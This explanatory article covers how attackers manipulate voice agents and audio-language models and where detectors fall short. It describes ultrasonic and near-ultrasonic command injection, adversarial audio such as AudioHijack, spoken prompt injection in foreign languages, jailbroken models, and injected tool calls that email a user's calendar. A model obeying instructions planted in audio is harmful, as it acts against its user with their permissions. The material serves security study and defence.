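# Audio attacks on voice agents and the limits of deepfake and adversarial audio detectors

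## What a voice agent hears and where attackers can reach it

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken input, answers in speech and can act through software tools such as a calendar, a search engine or a bank's payment service. People talk to these agents through phones, smart speakers, cars and ordinary telephone lines. Because the agent takes instructions from sound, anyone who can play sound near its microphone, or add sound to a recording it will process, may be able to steer what it does. Adversarial audio detectors are classifiers that try to flag such attacks. Many of them look for speech deepfakes, which are synthetic or converted speech passed off as a real person's.

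The harm an attack can do depends on the agent's tools. Fooling an agent that only answers questions produces a bad answer, but fooling one with a payment tool can move money. Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (2026) reports that customers of Zopa, a UK digital bank, can already send money to friends and settle invoices by voice. Zopa's own sample requests include "Move £50 to my holiday pot". OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) advertises telephone support for the company's newest voice model and a test on 97 spoken banking tasks. Four large US banks are more cautious, at least with other companies' software. They let outside agents see customer accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

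### From sound to tool call

Suppose a customer says "move 200 dollars to savings" to a bank's voice agent. The microphone turns the pressure waves of the speech into a varying voltage, and a converter samples that voltage, measuring it at fixed, very short intervals. The example code in OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, uses 24,000 samples per second, so a request lasting perhaps two seconds becomes 48,000 numbers. Samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, here 12,000 hertz. Sounds too high for people to hear, above about 20,000 hertz, can still reach the agent because microphone hardware can distort strong ultrasound into lower frequencies before the converter measures the voltage.

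A codec, a method of compressing audio, then usually shrinks the recording before it is sent to a server. Codecs save space partly by dropping detail that listeners rarely miss, which may remove some of the traces that deepfake detectors rely on. Other software subtracts the agent's own voice from the microphone signal, checks whether anyone is speaking and estimates when they have finished. Some systems also estimate whether the speaker was addressing the agent. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Voice Agents*, that mistakes at this stage can change the course of a conversation before any recognition has begun.

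In the simplest design, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio. A language model reads the transcript together with the conversation so far and a list of available tools, and produces a structured request such as `transfer(amount=200, to="savings")`. The bank's software should then check that the customer is allowed to make the transfer, ask for confirmation if the rules require it, carry out the transfer and check the balance to see whether the money arrived. If the recogniser writes "2,000" for "200" in a five-word command, the transfer is for ten times the intended amount even though the other four words are correct.

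Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a revisable guess about what someone said becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. Before that point, the system can drop a wrong guess with little consequence. An attacker who wants an unauthorised transfer has to get a false reading past that point.

### Cascaded pipelines, audio-language models and full-duplex agents

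The design above is a cascaded pipeline, a voice agent with separate parts for speech recognition, text processing and speech synthesis. An audio-language model takes audio directly, without a transcript. Its audio encoder is a network that converts the waveform into numbers for the language model. These may be continuous values, which a trained adaptor fits to the model's input, or discrete audio tokens, which sit in the same sequence as words. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a security survey by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), gives examples of both. With either form, tone of voice, background noise and any tampering can reach the language model. The cascade loses most of this information, but a developer can read the transcript, log it and run policy checks on it before the agent acts.

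Unless the developer adds separate components to record them, the transcript leaves out details that matter a great deal for security, including who spoke, from where, whether the voice was synthetic and whether a person could have heard it. The command "move 200 dollars to savings" produces the same transcript whether it comes from the account holder, a child, a character on television, a stranger on the phone using a copy of the account holder's voice, or an ultrasonic transmitter that nobody in the room can hear. In some products the bank may never receive the sound. The Next Web (2026) noted that voice prompts to the assistant of Starling, another UK bank, come through the dictation feature of the phone's keyboard, so a detector would probably have to run on the phone.

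*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) proposes a measure of this loss. For audio A, its transcript T and the answer Y to some question about the audio, the "acoustic surplus" is I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the bank request, the surplus is about zero for the question "which account should receive the money?" because the words answer it. For "is this the account holder?", almost all the useful information is in the sound.

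An audio-language model has access to that extra information, but it may not use it. Billa compared four audio-language models with cascades, pairing three of them with cascades that contained the same language model. One of these, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade when sorting news stories by topic. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 out of 1, and when both were wrong they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Detecting sarcasm is a better test, because tone should help. The three models with downloadable weights scored between 52.8% and 61.0% on it, against 60.0% for a strong cascade, and only Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly did better, at 68.1%. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use more of the information in the sound.

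*Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that audio-language models trained on audio alone learn shortcuts tied to the content of the speech, which work on familiar data but are unreliable elsewhere. *Textual Acoustic Grounding for Generalizable LLM-Based Deepfake Voice Detection* (2026) also attributes the acoustic cues such models miss to a heavy bias towards meaning. A voice agent may therefore fail to detect a cloned voice even when it receives the audio directly.

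A full-duplex agent listens while it speaks. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* describes how ChatGPT's voice mode came to do this. The first version was a cascade of three models, and the second was a single model that took turns. GPT-Live, which OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) announced as the new default, listens and speaks at the same time. This makes conversation smoother, but Wang and colleagues warn that continuous listening lets ambient sound enter the interaction unless the system tracks where each sound came from.

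Timing gets harder too. If the customer says "move 200 dollars to savings, no, make that 20", the agent may already be preparing the larger transfer. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live*, another developer guide, cautions that stopping the agent's speech doesn't stop backend work. Faster responses can also be less accurate. Xu and colleagues cite a full-duplex model, DuplexSLA, that scored 85.56% on structured tool calls with a delay of 0.648 seconds, compared with 91.33% and 2.77 seconds for a cascade.

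GPT-Live brings the transcript back for tool calls. The voice model handles the conversation, but a separate backend model chooses the tool calls, and according to the migration guide, the audio does not automatically go to that backend. OpenAI's documentation on delegation tells developers to expect transcripts with mistakes, unfinished phrases and later corrections. Unless the developer also sends the audio to the backend, it chooses the transfer from text, much as it would in a cascade.

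### Three families of attack

Ultrasonic attacks exploit distortion in the microphone. The attacker uses a transmitter to send speech on a carrier tone too high for people to hear, and the distortion turns part of the signal back into ordinary speech frequencies. Every later stage can then work perfectly, with the recogniser accurately transcribing a sentence that nobody in the room heard. Wang and colleagues group this method with others that reach the sensor through vibrating surfaces or light, and note that success depends heavily on the device and the conditions of delivery.

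An attacker who controls a recording can also hide instructions in sound that people hear and find unremarkable, such as music, the soundtrack of a video or a recorded meeting. One method is perturbed audio, in which the attacker alters the waveform slightly so that the recogniser or the audio encoder misreads it while listeners notice little or nothing. A cruder method needs no signal processing. A voice in the recording speaks an instruction, and the language model acts on it as if the user had given it. Both methods count as auditory prompt injection when a third party places the instructions in audio that an agent processes for its user.

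An attacker who uses a cloned voice controls a speech generator, meaning any system that produces synthetic speech from text or from another voice. The recogniser transcribes the words correctly, but the clone deceives whatever establishes who is speaking, which may be voice-verification software or an employee who takes over the call. Xu and colleagues stress that even a genuine, correctly identified speaker may lack the authority to order a particular operation.

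Wang and colleagues put the common failure into a short formula. From the sound x and the context c, a system estimates the source ŝ and the intended addressee d̂. A policy P then decides whether to allow the requested operation u:

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

The same policy would return a\* if given the true source and addressee. A security failure occurs when â = 1 (allow) but a\* = 0 (refuse). A cloned voice corrupts the source estimate ŝ, and a line of television dialogue that the agent mistakes for a command corrupts the addressee estimate d̂. The formula treats u as known, but perturbed audio can corrupt it too, by making the recogniser transcribe a request that nobody made.

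### The attacker as user and the attacker as third party

These attacks also differ in how much of the conversation the attacker controls. In a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, the attacker is the user and chooses the whole input. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from an attack by a third party, who can alter only the audio data and neither sees nor controls what the user asks. The third party might tamper with a clip before a user uploads it, speak in an online meeting that an assistant is following, or post a recording where an agent will fetch it automatically. This attack is harder, because the audio has to work whatever the user says and must not alarm a user who may be listening. But if it succeeds, the agent acts with the victim's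 permissions, which a jailbreaker does not get.

A caller using a cloned voice falls between these cases. Like a user, the caller can steer the whole conversation, but they want permissions that belong to someone else.

Some users attack a voice agent by persuading it in their own voice, which leaves a deepfake detector nothing to detect. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated voice agents for a bank call centre, an IT help desk and a logistics dispatcher, and tested them with an automated caller that adapted its approach after each reply. When the agents could query the customer database but not read the raw records, attempts to bypass authentication or extract private data failed. Attempts to gain extra privileges, plant false instructions or waste the agent's resources still sometimes succeeded.

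### Detectors and their error rates

Each family of attacks needs its own kind of detector. An ultrasonic injection detector checks for physical traces of the carrier or of the microphone's distortion. A perturbed-audio detector checks for signs that someone altered the waveform to mislead a model. A deepfake detector compares the signal with patterns learned from real and synthetic speech. Deepfake detection differs from speaker verification, which tests whether a voice matches a stored sample, as a good clone is designed to do.

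All three need the audio itself, preferably with little lost on the way. The GPT-Live migration guide describes a setup that would suit them, although the guide uses it to tell an answering machine from a person. The application sends a copy of the incoming audio to a second, audio-capable model, which classifies it, may answer "unknown" and can revise its answer as more audio arrives. A deepfake detector could receive a copy of the audio in the same way.

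Most detectors give each recording a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags it. Two kinds of error follow. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate audio that the detector wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it wrongly passes. Suppose a bank tries a deepfake detector on 100 recordings of real speech and 100 deepfakes, with scores from 0 to 1 and higher scores for speech that seems more synthetic. The invented results might look like this:

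| Threshold | Real recordings flagged | Deepfakes passed | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 25 | 1% | 25% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where a detector's false alarm rate equals its miss rate, here 8%. Lower is better, and 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a detector's performance in one number that does not depend on the choice of threshold.

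A bank, however, has to choose one threshold. If it receives 10,000 calls a day and 10 of them are deepfakes, the detector would catch about 9 of them at the 0.5 threshold but also flag about 800 honest customers. At 0.7, it would flag about 100 honest customers and miss two or three deepfakes.

A detector can also fail without any change in its EER. Researchers calculate the EER by trying different thresholds on test recordings whose true labels they know, but a deployed detector uses a threshold fixed in advance. If a new telephone system raised every score by 0.2, the scores for real and synthetic speech would be as far apart as before, so the EER would stay at 8%. But the bank's threshold of 0.5 would now act as 0.3 used to, and the detector would flag one honest caller in five. This is a simple case of domain shift, a difference between the audio a detector was trained on and the audio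 it receives in use.

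## Ultrasonic commands that people cannot hear

The microphone distortion that makes ultrasonic attacks possible also limits their range and leaves traces that a detector can look for.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

An ideal microphone would only scale the sound it receives. If the sound pressure at some moment is s, the output would be A·s, where A is a constant. Real microphones come close to this with everyday sounds, but strong ultrasound reveals an error. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, modelled it by adding a squared term:

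output = A·s + B·s²

B is small, so the squared term barely matters for quiet sounds. But doubling the pressure doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so the error grows quickly with loudness.

Let m be the waveform of the spoken command and f the frequency of an ultrasonic carrier tone. The attacker makes the strength of the carrier follow the voice, as AM radio does:

s = (1 + m)·cos(2πft)

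Since cos²x = ½ + ½cos(2x), the square of this signal is

s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)²·cos(4πft)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency. The microphone's low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, takes it out along with the original ultrasound in A·s. Expanding the part that remains gives

B·(½ + m + m²/2)

The ½ is a constant and makes no sound. The m is the spoken command, restored to its original frequencies. The m²/2 is distortion that would be absent if a person had spoken to the device.

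Suppose, for example, that the command is a 1 kHz tone on a 30 kHz carrier. The transmitted sound then contains 29, 30 and 31 kHz, all inaudible. Squaring creates new tones at the sums and differences of these frequencies. The filter removes the sums, which lie between 58 and 62 kHz, but leaves the differences in the recording, at 1 kHz (30 − 29 and 31 − 30) and 2 kHz (31 − 29). The 1 kHz tone is the command, and the 2 kHz tone is the residue, with a quarter of the command's amplitude.

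Filtering out ultrasound in software doesn't help, because the distortion puts the command in the same frequencies as normal speech before the converter samples the signal. A filter that removed the command would remove the user's voice too. The microphone's own low-pass filter also helps the attacker by discarding the ultrasound that would have revealed the attack.

A defender can look for the residue that an ultrasonic command leaves in the microphone's recording. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes this residue for speech. A voice consists of a fundamental frequency and its multiples, each occupying a narrow band. When the microphone squares the signal, every band also produces a copy of itself near zero hertz. The recording therefore has energy below 50 hertz that rises and falls with the voice, where real speech has almost none. Because the squared signal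 is never negative, it also skews the waveform towards positive values.

### From short commands to long prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, across 16 kinds of device. They made phones place calls and switch to airplane mode, and they manipulated an Audi's navigation system. In the same year, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported success in every attempt on an Android phone 3 metres away and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away.

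Turning up the volume is a poor way to extend the attack's range, because loudspeakers distort ultrasound too, and a powerful one starts to emit the command as audible speech. Roy and colleagues reduced this leakage by spreading the signal over 61 small speakers, and achieved a range of about 7 metres. SurfingAttack (2020) instead sent the ultrasound through a table top to a phone lying on it.

All of these attacks needed special transmitters. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) instead used frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which most adults can't hear but many ordinary speakers can play. The attacker hides the signal in an app, a web page or a video, and the victim's own speaker plays it. Of 17 devices in the results, 10 were vulnerable to a signal from their own speaker and 16 to one from a second device nearby. An audible reply from the assistant might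 alert the owner, and only three devices, all iPhones, could be attacked from their own speaker without one.

MP3 compression stopped NUIT's attack on Siri by removing the high frequencies it needed, but AAC compression preserved them. Attacks on Google's assistant, Alexa and Cortana worked in both formats because those assistants' wake words need less bandwidth. Background noise at the level of a busy café cut the success rate for commands to 40% when the speaker and the target were 25 centimetres apart.

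#### Attacks through solid surfaces

*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also sends commands through a table top, as SurfingAttack did. A solid surface carries different frequencies at different speeds, so parts of a command arrive at slightly different times, which distorts the words. SurfingAttack ignored this effect. SUAD estimates how far away the phone is and distorts the command in the opposite way before sending it, so the table's distortion largely cancels out. It also imitates the owner's voice, because some assistants check who is saying the wake word.

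The researchers tried both attacks on six phones: an iPhone 12 and 13, a Samsung S6 and S24, a Huawei Mate X6 and a Google Pixel 3. SUAD's median success rate at waking the assistant was above 89.8% on every phone, while SurfingAttack's was no higher than 74%. For complete commands such as "turn on camera", SUAD's median stayed above 82.8%. With the stronger of two transmitter settings, SUAD succeeded 84% of the time through a 10-millimetre wooden board but only about 33% through a 20-millimetre one.

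These results may be somewhat inflated because the training data included the same table materials as the tests. The attacker also has to hide a transmitter under the right table beforehand. Still, the attack worked on a phone released in 2024, so manufacturers had not eliminated the weakness seven years after DolphinAttack.

#### Attacks on language models

The early attacks delivered a few words that a voice assistant could already handle. A language model can follow much longer instructions, but distortion is more likely to ruin a long instruction. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how microphones and rooms distort near-ultrasonic signals and compensated for the average distortion in advance. They used this method to play jailbreak prompts through ordinary speakers.

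Among commercial models, the attack worked best on GLM-4-Air, which answered 94% of the prompts without refusing. Its answers scored 0.925 out of 1 on a measure of how specific and convincing they were. Grok-4 complied with 78%. Among audio-language models, GLM-4-Voice complied with 98% and Qwen-Omni-Turbo with 58%.

Much of this success came from the wording of the prompts. When the researchers removed the structured template, Grok-4's compliance fell from 78% to about 18%. The recogniser's word error rate is a better measure of the ultrasonic channel itself. It was between 2% and 4% in tests with background noise and speech, which is low enough for most instructions.

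Thirty-two listeners tried to distinguish recordings containing the hidden prompts from recordings of background sound alone. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. But the youngest listener was 21, and Xia and colleagues caution that some young people can hear these frequencies.

The more serious possibility is that an attacker plays a stranger's phone an instruction to use the victim's tools. Playing it a jailbreak wouldn't gain the attacker much, since they could type the same prompt into their own account. Ling and colleagues argue that their method would work equally well for instructions to use tools, but they measured the models' answers and did not test whether an agent would make a transfer or send a message.

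### How far the attacks reach

The reported ranges are hard to compare directly, because each team counted success differently:

| Attack | Route | Reported reach | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, 2017 | Air | 2 cm to 1.75 m | Every word recognised |
| Roy and colleagues, 2018 | Air, from 61 speakers | About 7 m on average | Wake word recognised half the time |
| NUIT, 2023 | Air, from a television | 32 cm to 4.6 m | At least 80% of attempts |
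| SUAD, 2025 | Table top | 1.13 m to 1.58 m | Command executed half the time |
| Sirens' Whisper, 2026 | Air, from an ordinary speaker | 4 m, the longest distance tested | Grok-4 complied with 76% of prompts |

Distance weakens these attacks faster than it weakens speech. In open air, sound pressure roughly halves each time the distance doubles. Because of the squared term, halving the pressure cuts the command's amplitude to a quarter. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech.

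Obstacles also limit these attacks. Roy and colleagues could attack from outside a house through open windows, but not when the doors and windows were closed. In Liu and colleagues' tests at 50 centimetres, larger objects on the table blocked DolphinAttack more, but had little effect on the two attacks that travelled through the table.

The differences between devices are just as large. DolphinAttack could give Siri a command from 1.75 metres away on an iPhone 4s but from only 4 centimetres away on an iPhone 6s. Two iPhone SEs gave similar results, which suggests that the microphone hardware is the main cause. NUIT attacks played from the same Samsung television worked on an LG phone 4.6 metres away but on an iPhone XR only 35 centimetres away.

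Laboratory results can also overstate the danger to current products. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested six kinds of attack on commercial assistants and found the assistants more resistant than earlier research suggested. The survey concentrates on attacks such as voice cloning and perturbed audio, so it is only indirect evidence about ultrasound.

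A voice agent that answers telephone calls has no microphone in a room, so the microphone at risk is the one in the customer's phone. An attacker who calls the agent gains nothing from ultrasound because they can simply speak. But a hidden ultrasonic transmitter near a customer who is already talking to the agent could add a sentence to the call, and the line would carry it like any other speech. The attacker would have to be near a particular customer at the right moment, which makes this a poor way to attack many people.

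An attacker could also send hidden commands to a device at the other end of a call. *Hackster*'s article *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant* describes sending them through voice calls and Zoom meetings. Traditional telephone lines carry nothing close to 16 kHz, so the attack would need a service with much higher audio bandwidth.

### Blocking and detecting ultrasound

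#### Changing the microphone

Ideally, a device would stop ultrasound before any distortion occurs. The iPhone 6 Plus happens to have hardware that resists attack. DolphinAttack could wake it only from 2 centimetres away, and NUIT failed completely. Xia and colleagues traced this to the phone's low-gain amplifier, which boosts the signal less. The amplifier's output started to distort at 115 decibels, compared with 73 decibels for the iPhone X.

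The same amplifier made the phone less sensitive to quiet speech. A user speaking softly couldn't wake Siri on it from 2 metres away, while the iPhone X and XR responded from more than 5 metres. A filter that blocks only ultrasound would avoid this problem, though NUIT's frequencies start so close to the audible range that the filter would need a very sharp cut-off.

The filter's position matters too. Xia and colleagues attribute the distortion to the amplifier, but Ling and colleagues also attribute it to the diaphragm, the thin membrane that moves with the sound. If the diaphragm contributes, an electrical filter behind it can't prevent that part of the distortion. In *Mitigating Inaudible Ultrasound Attacks on Voice Assistants With Acoustic Metamaterials*, Lloyd, Ludwikowski and colleagues (2023) investigated metamaterials, structures engineered to control how sound passes through them.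 Such a structure in front of the microphone could block ultrasound before it reaches the diaphragm. However, redesigning new microphones won't protect devices people already own.

#### Looking for traces in the recording

Software detectors can run on existing devices. Most look for the residue or other signs that the microphone has converted ultrasound into speech. Xia and colleagues instead proposed a detector that compares the speech with any near-ultrasound left in the recording and raises an alarm if the two rise and fall together.

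*Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents NormDetect, a detector that learns only from legitimate recordings. It reconstructs each new recording from learned patterns and treats a large error as a sign of attack. Training only on legitimate recordings matters for unseen devices, because microphones distort ultrasound in different ways, while normal speech looks much the same on all of them.

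| Detector | Test material | Result | Variety of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 recordings of "Hey Siri" | No errors | No test across devices |
| Roy and colleagues | Recordings from a collection of 12 hours | Caught 98% of attacks; 97% of alarms were correct | One phone model and separate microphone chips, with no retraining for each device |
| Xia and colleagues | 300 recordings of a wake word | No errors | One phone |
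| Li and colleagues (NormDetect) | 383,320 samples | EER of 2.23% | 24 devices, with no reliance on samples from particular devices |

NormDetect has the strongest evidence here. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen legitimate recording, was 99.48%. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also tested a detector widely, on sensors, recorders, smartphones and tablets, and reported an average AUC of 98%.

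Even a detector with a low error rate can raise enough false alarms to annoy people in daily use. Roy and colleagues collected 7 hours of attacks and 5 hours of real speech. If their test had the same mix, their figures imply a false alarm rate of about 4%, or one false alarm a day in a household that gives 25 commands a day. At NormDetect's equal error rate, the same household would get a false alarm about every two days.

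NUIT also raises doubts about detectors that rely on the residue, because it modulates the carrier differently from DolphinAttack and leaves a much weaker residue. Xia and colleagues compared spectrograms (plots of a recording's frequencies over time) of "Hey Siri" from both attacks. The DolphinAttack version contained the low-frequency energy and high-frequency distortion that earlier detectors look for, but the NUIT version contained neither.

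Their own detector has a different weakness. It needs the recording to contain near-ultrasound, though they expected it to work on any existing device. Ling and colleagues checked three devices and found near-ultrasound only in recordings from a Redmi Note 12. An iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision microphone had filtered it out but still picked up the hidden prompts.

#### Using several microphones

Smart speakers often have several microphones, and because air absorbs ultrasound strongly, an ultrasonic attack should fade more than speech between one microphone and the next. Roy and colleagues found that this difference reliably separated attacks from speech until they used two transmitters at once, which made the difference look normal. They did not report results for this method on unseen devices. The expected difference depends on the spacing of the microphones, so a threshold chosen for one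 product may not suit another. Xia and colleagues add that many phones and watches don't have the microphones this method needs.

#### Protective ultrasound

Liu and colleagues designed a defence in which the phone continuously plays a quiet ultrasonic signal through its own speaker. During an attack, the microphone's distortion mixes this signal with the attacker's and converts both to speech frequencies, where the protective signal garbles the command. Without an attack, the protective signal stays ultrasonic and hardly affects the user's speech.

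In tests at 50 centimetres, this defence blocked more than 98% of attempts by SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack, and the phone still responded to normal wake words. But the researchers say they adjusted the signal until it worked on every sample in their test set, so it may do less well against new commands. They don't report testing it on phones that weren't used to develop it. The signal plays at 18 kHz, a range that Zhang and colleagues avoided in their attack because children can hear it.

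The tests also covered only commands meant to wake the assistant. A full-duplex agent is already listening during a conversation, so an attacker could skip the wake word. The defence would then have to garble any sentence the attacker might send.

#### Where a detector has to run

Both kinds of evidence can disappear before the audio reaches a company's servers. At the sampling rate in OpenAI's example code, audio contains nothing above 12 kHz, so a server can't check it for near-ultrasound. Traditional telephone lines carry only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, so they remove both the near-ultrasound and the energy below 50 Hz. The injected command still gets through, along with any residue that overlaps the speech in frequency. To check for the evidence that the phone line removes, a bank would need a detector on the customer's phone with access to the sound before the phone compresses it for the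 call.

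## Instructions hidden in audible sound, and attempts to detect them

An attacker who uses ultrasound has to get a transmitter close to the victim's microphone. Hiding an instruction in audible sound avoids this, because the attacker can put it in a recording that the victim later gives to a voice agent. This attack doesn't depend on microphone distortion, so the recording has none of the traces that ultrasonic detectors look for.

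### From false transcripts to unauthorised actions

Early work on perturbed audio targeted speech recognisers. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took a recording x and searched for the quietest added sound δ that would make a recogniser C write a phrase t of their choice:

minimise dBₓ(δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

dBₓ(δ) compares the loudest point of the added sound with the loudest point of the recording, in decibels, so a more negative value means a quieter change. The researchers had white-box access, meaning they knew the recogniser's complete structure and parameters. They could calculate how a tiny change to each sample would affect the transcript, and keep adjusting the samples until the transcript matched the phrase.

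The method worked every time on 100 recordings, each tested with ten false phrases. The added sound averaged −31 decibels relative to the speech, so its loudest point was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. The method could also make the recogniser transcribe classical music as sentences, with the added sound at −20 decibels, or write nothing while a person was speaking. But the files were fed directly to the recogniser, not played through a loudspeaker. Decibels are also only a rough guide to what people notice.

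In a cascaded pipeline, a false transcript may be enough to cause a false action. An audio-language model instead responds to the recording and the user's request together. Chen and colleagues therefore stated the attacker's problem differently. Let M be the model, x_d the original recording, x̂_d the altered one and x_c whatever the user says or types. The attacker wants

Behaviour(M(x̂_d, x_c)) = B, with Similarity(x̂_d, x_d) > s

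where B is the behaviour the attacker has chosen and s is the similarity needed to avoid alarming a listener.

An attacker can now aim for an action, such as getting the agent to email the user's calendar to a stranger. Since the attacker can't see the user's request, an altered recording of a meeting has to work whether the user asks for a summary or a translation. Mixing in a voice that speaks the instruction would be simpler, but the user might hear it, and some audio-language models don't follow spoken instructions.

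### AudioHijack

AudioHijack, an attack by Chen and colleagues, alters the sound of a recording so that the attacker's chosen words become the model's most likely reply. The recording contains no hidden voice. An attacker who only wants to mislead the user might choose a false claim or a phishing link. One who wants to misuse a tool chooses a tool call, or a phrase that leads the model to produce one, and the software around the model then runs the call as if the user had asked for it.

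The attacker controls only the audio data but knows the model's architecture and weights. Those details would be hard to get for a closed model, but anyone can download an open one, and companies sometimes offer commercial versions of the models they release.

Much of the difficulty is that the attacker does not know what the user will request. As a language model produces each word, its attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes. Chen and colleagues found that in failed attacks, most of the attention went to the user's request rather than the altered audio. They therefore designed the audio to attract attention and prepared it using many sample requests. In tests on one model, Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared for a single request produced the intended behaviour only 18% to 65% of the time when the request changed, while recordings prepared for many requests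 did so more than 77% of the time.

#### Results on open models

The researchers tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour in 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 100 requests to prepare each recording and 100 different ones to test it. Three other language models judged whether the replies showed the intended behaviour, except in the tool tests, which succeeded only if the tool call ran with the right arguments.

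Success averaged between 84% and 94% for the five kinds that involve no tools. SpeechGPT was the main exception, at 15% to 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 different audio tokens, which probably leaves an attacker less room for small adjustments.

Only three of the models supported tools. The researchers made them search the web, download a file, or look up the user's calendar and email it to someone. These tests had both the lowest and the highest average success rates in the paper, 79% and 96%. The lowest was for the calendar attack, which needs two tool calls in a row. Voxtral-Mini completed it only 59% of the time because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The model did this without any added defence, which suggests that requiring confirmation would help.

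Longer recordings weakened the attack. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the smallest model claimed 97% of the time that it couldn't hear the audio. With a ten-minute clip, the rate fell to 58%, though altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. The researchers did not report the same test for tool misuse.

#### Whether people would notice

The paper's title calls the attack imperceptible, but the researchers only measured the signal and did no listening tests. AudioHijack alters a recording so that the changes resemble room echo. The researchers compared the altered recording with a version of the original to which they had added natural echo. The difference averaged less than one seven-hundredth of the signal's power, but this figure leaves out the echo itself. A user who had never heard the original might well take the echo for a property of the room, but this is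 a guess.

#### Results on commercial models

Chen and colleagues also attacked three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer through their commercial services. They prepared the audio on downloadable models and sent it to the commercial ones:

| Misbehaviour | What the model does | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory blindness | Claims it cannot hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
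| Prompt refusal | Declines a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Disinformation | States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing delivery | Gives the user a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Persona control | Adopts another character | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | Makes a call the user did not request | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers chose 50 attacks that had already succeeded on the downloadable model. The percentages in the table therefore show how often a working attack carried over, and a new attack would probably succeed less often. The researchers also defined the tools themselves. A bank or an email provider that built a product on the same model could add its own permission checks, and the study did not test any such product.

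Audio prepared on Voxtral Mini caused tool misuse 41% of the time on the larger Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. An attacker may therefore not need the exact model, although transfer between unrelated families of models remained poor.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes an attack that requires even less knowledge of the target model. It uses only the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio, a version of the openly available recogniser Whisper. The attack produces a single noise that, when added to any recording, pushes the encoder's output towards the output for a chosen spoken command.

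The experiment used three such noises, for "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". An attack counted as successful if the model transcribed the command exactly. Average success across three collections of unseen speech, which included speakers with American, British and Australian accents, was between 73% and 93%. No door was connected, so the experiment shows only that the noises can control what the model transcribes. A developer's own checks might still prevent the action.

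### Speaking over the user

An attacker can also add an instruction while the user is talking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this auditory prompt injection with an attacker who knows nothing about the model's weights and can only play sound nearby. The injected voice competes with the user's voice, and its wording presents the instruction as a new task.

The researchers combined 200 pairs of harmless and malicious instructions with ten methods of disguising the malicious one. Some methods delivered it by ultrasound. Others distorted the voice to resemble noise, or left it audible but sped it up, translated it or put it into a dialect. The researchers then gave the mixed audio to eleven models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated tools.

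On average, the models followed the malicious instruction 49% of the time, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's lower rate doesn't make it the safer choice, because it carried out only 42% of the user's requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that understands difficult audio well will also understand it when it comes from an attacker.

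Foreign-language instructions succeeded 72% of the time, while whispered instructions succeeded 6% of the time. An attacker needs only a translation to make the foreign-language version, with no signal processing or knowledge of machine learning.

The attacks often disrupted the user's own task. The models completed an average of 76% of the user's requests without an attack and 25% with one. A user who asks for the weather and gets no answer may become suspicious, but the agent may already have sent a message by then.

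Physical tests gave more mixed results. With the source half a metre from the device, the average success rate was 69% when the source faced the device and 28% when it pointed at a right angle. A foreign-language instruction worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance between 2 and 5 metres, but 12 combinations are too few to give a reliable success rate.

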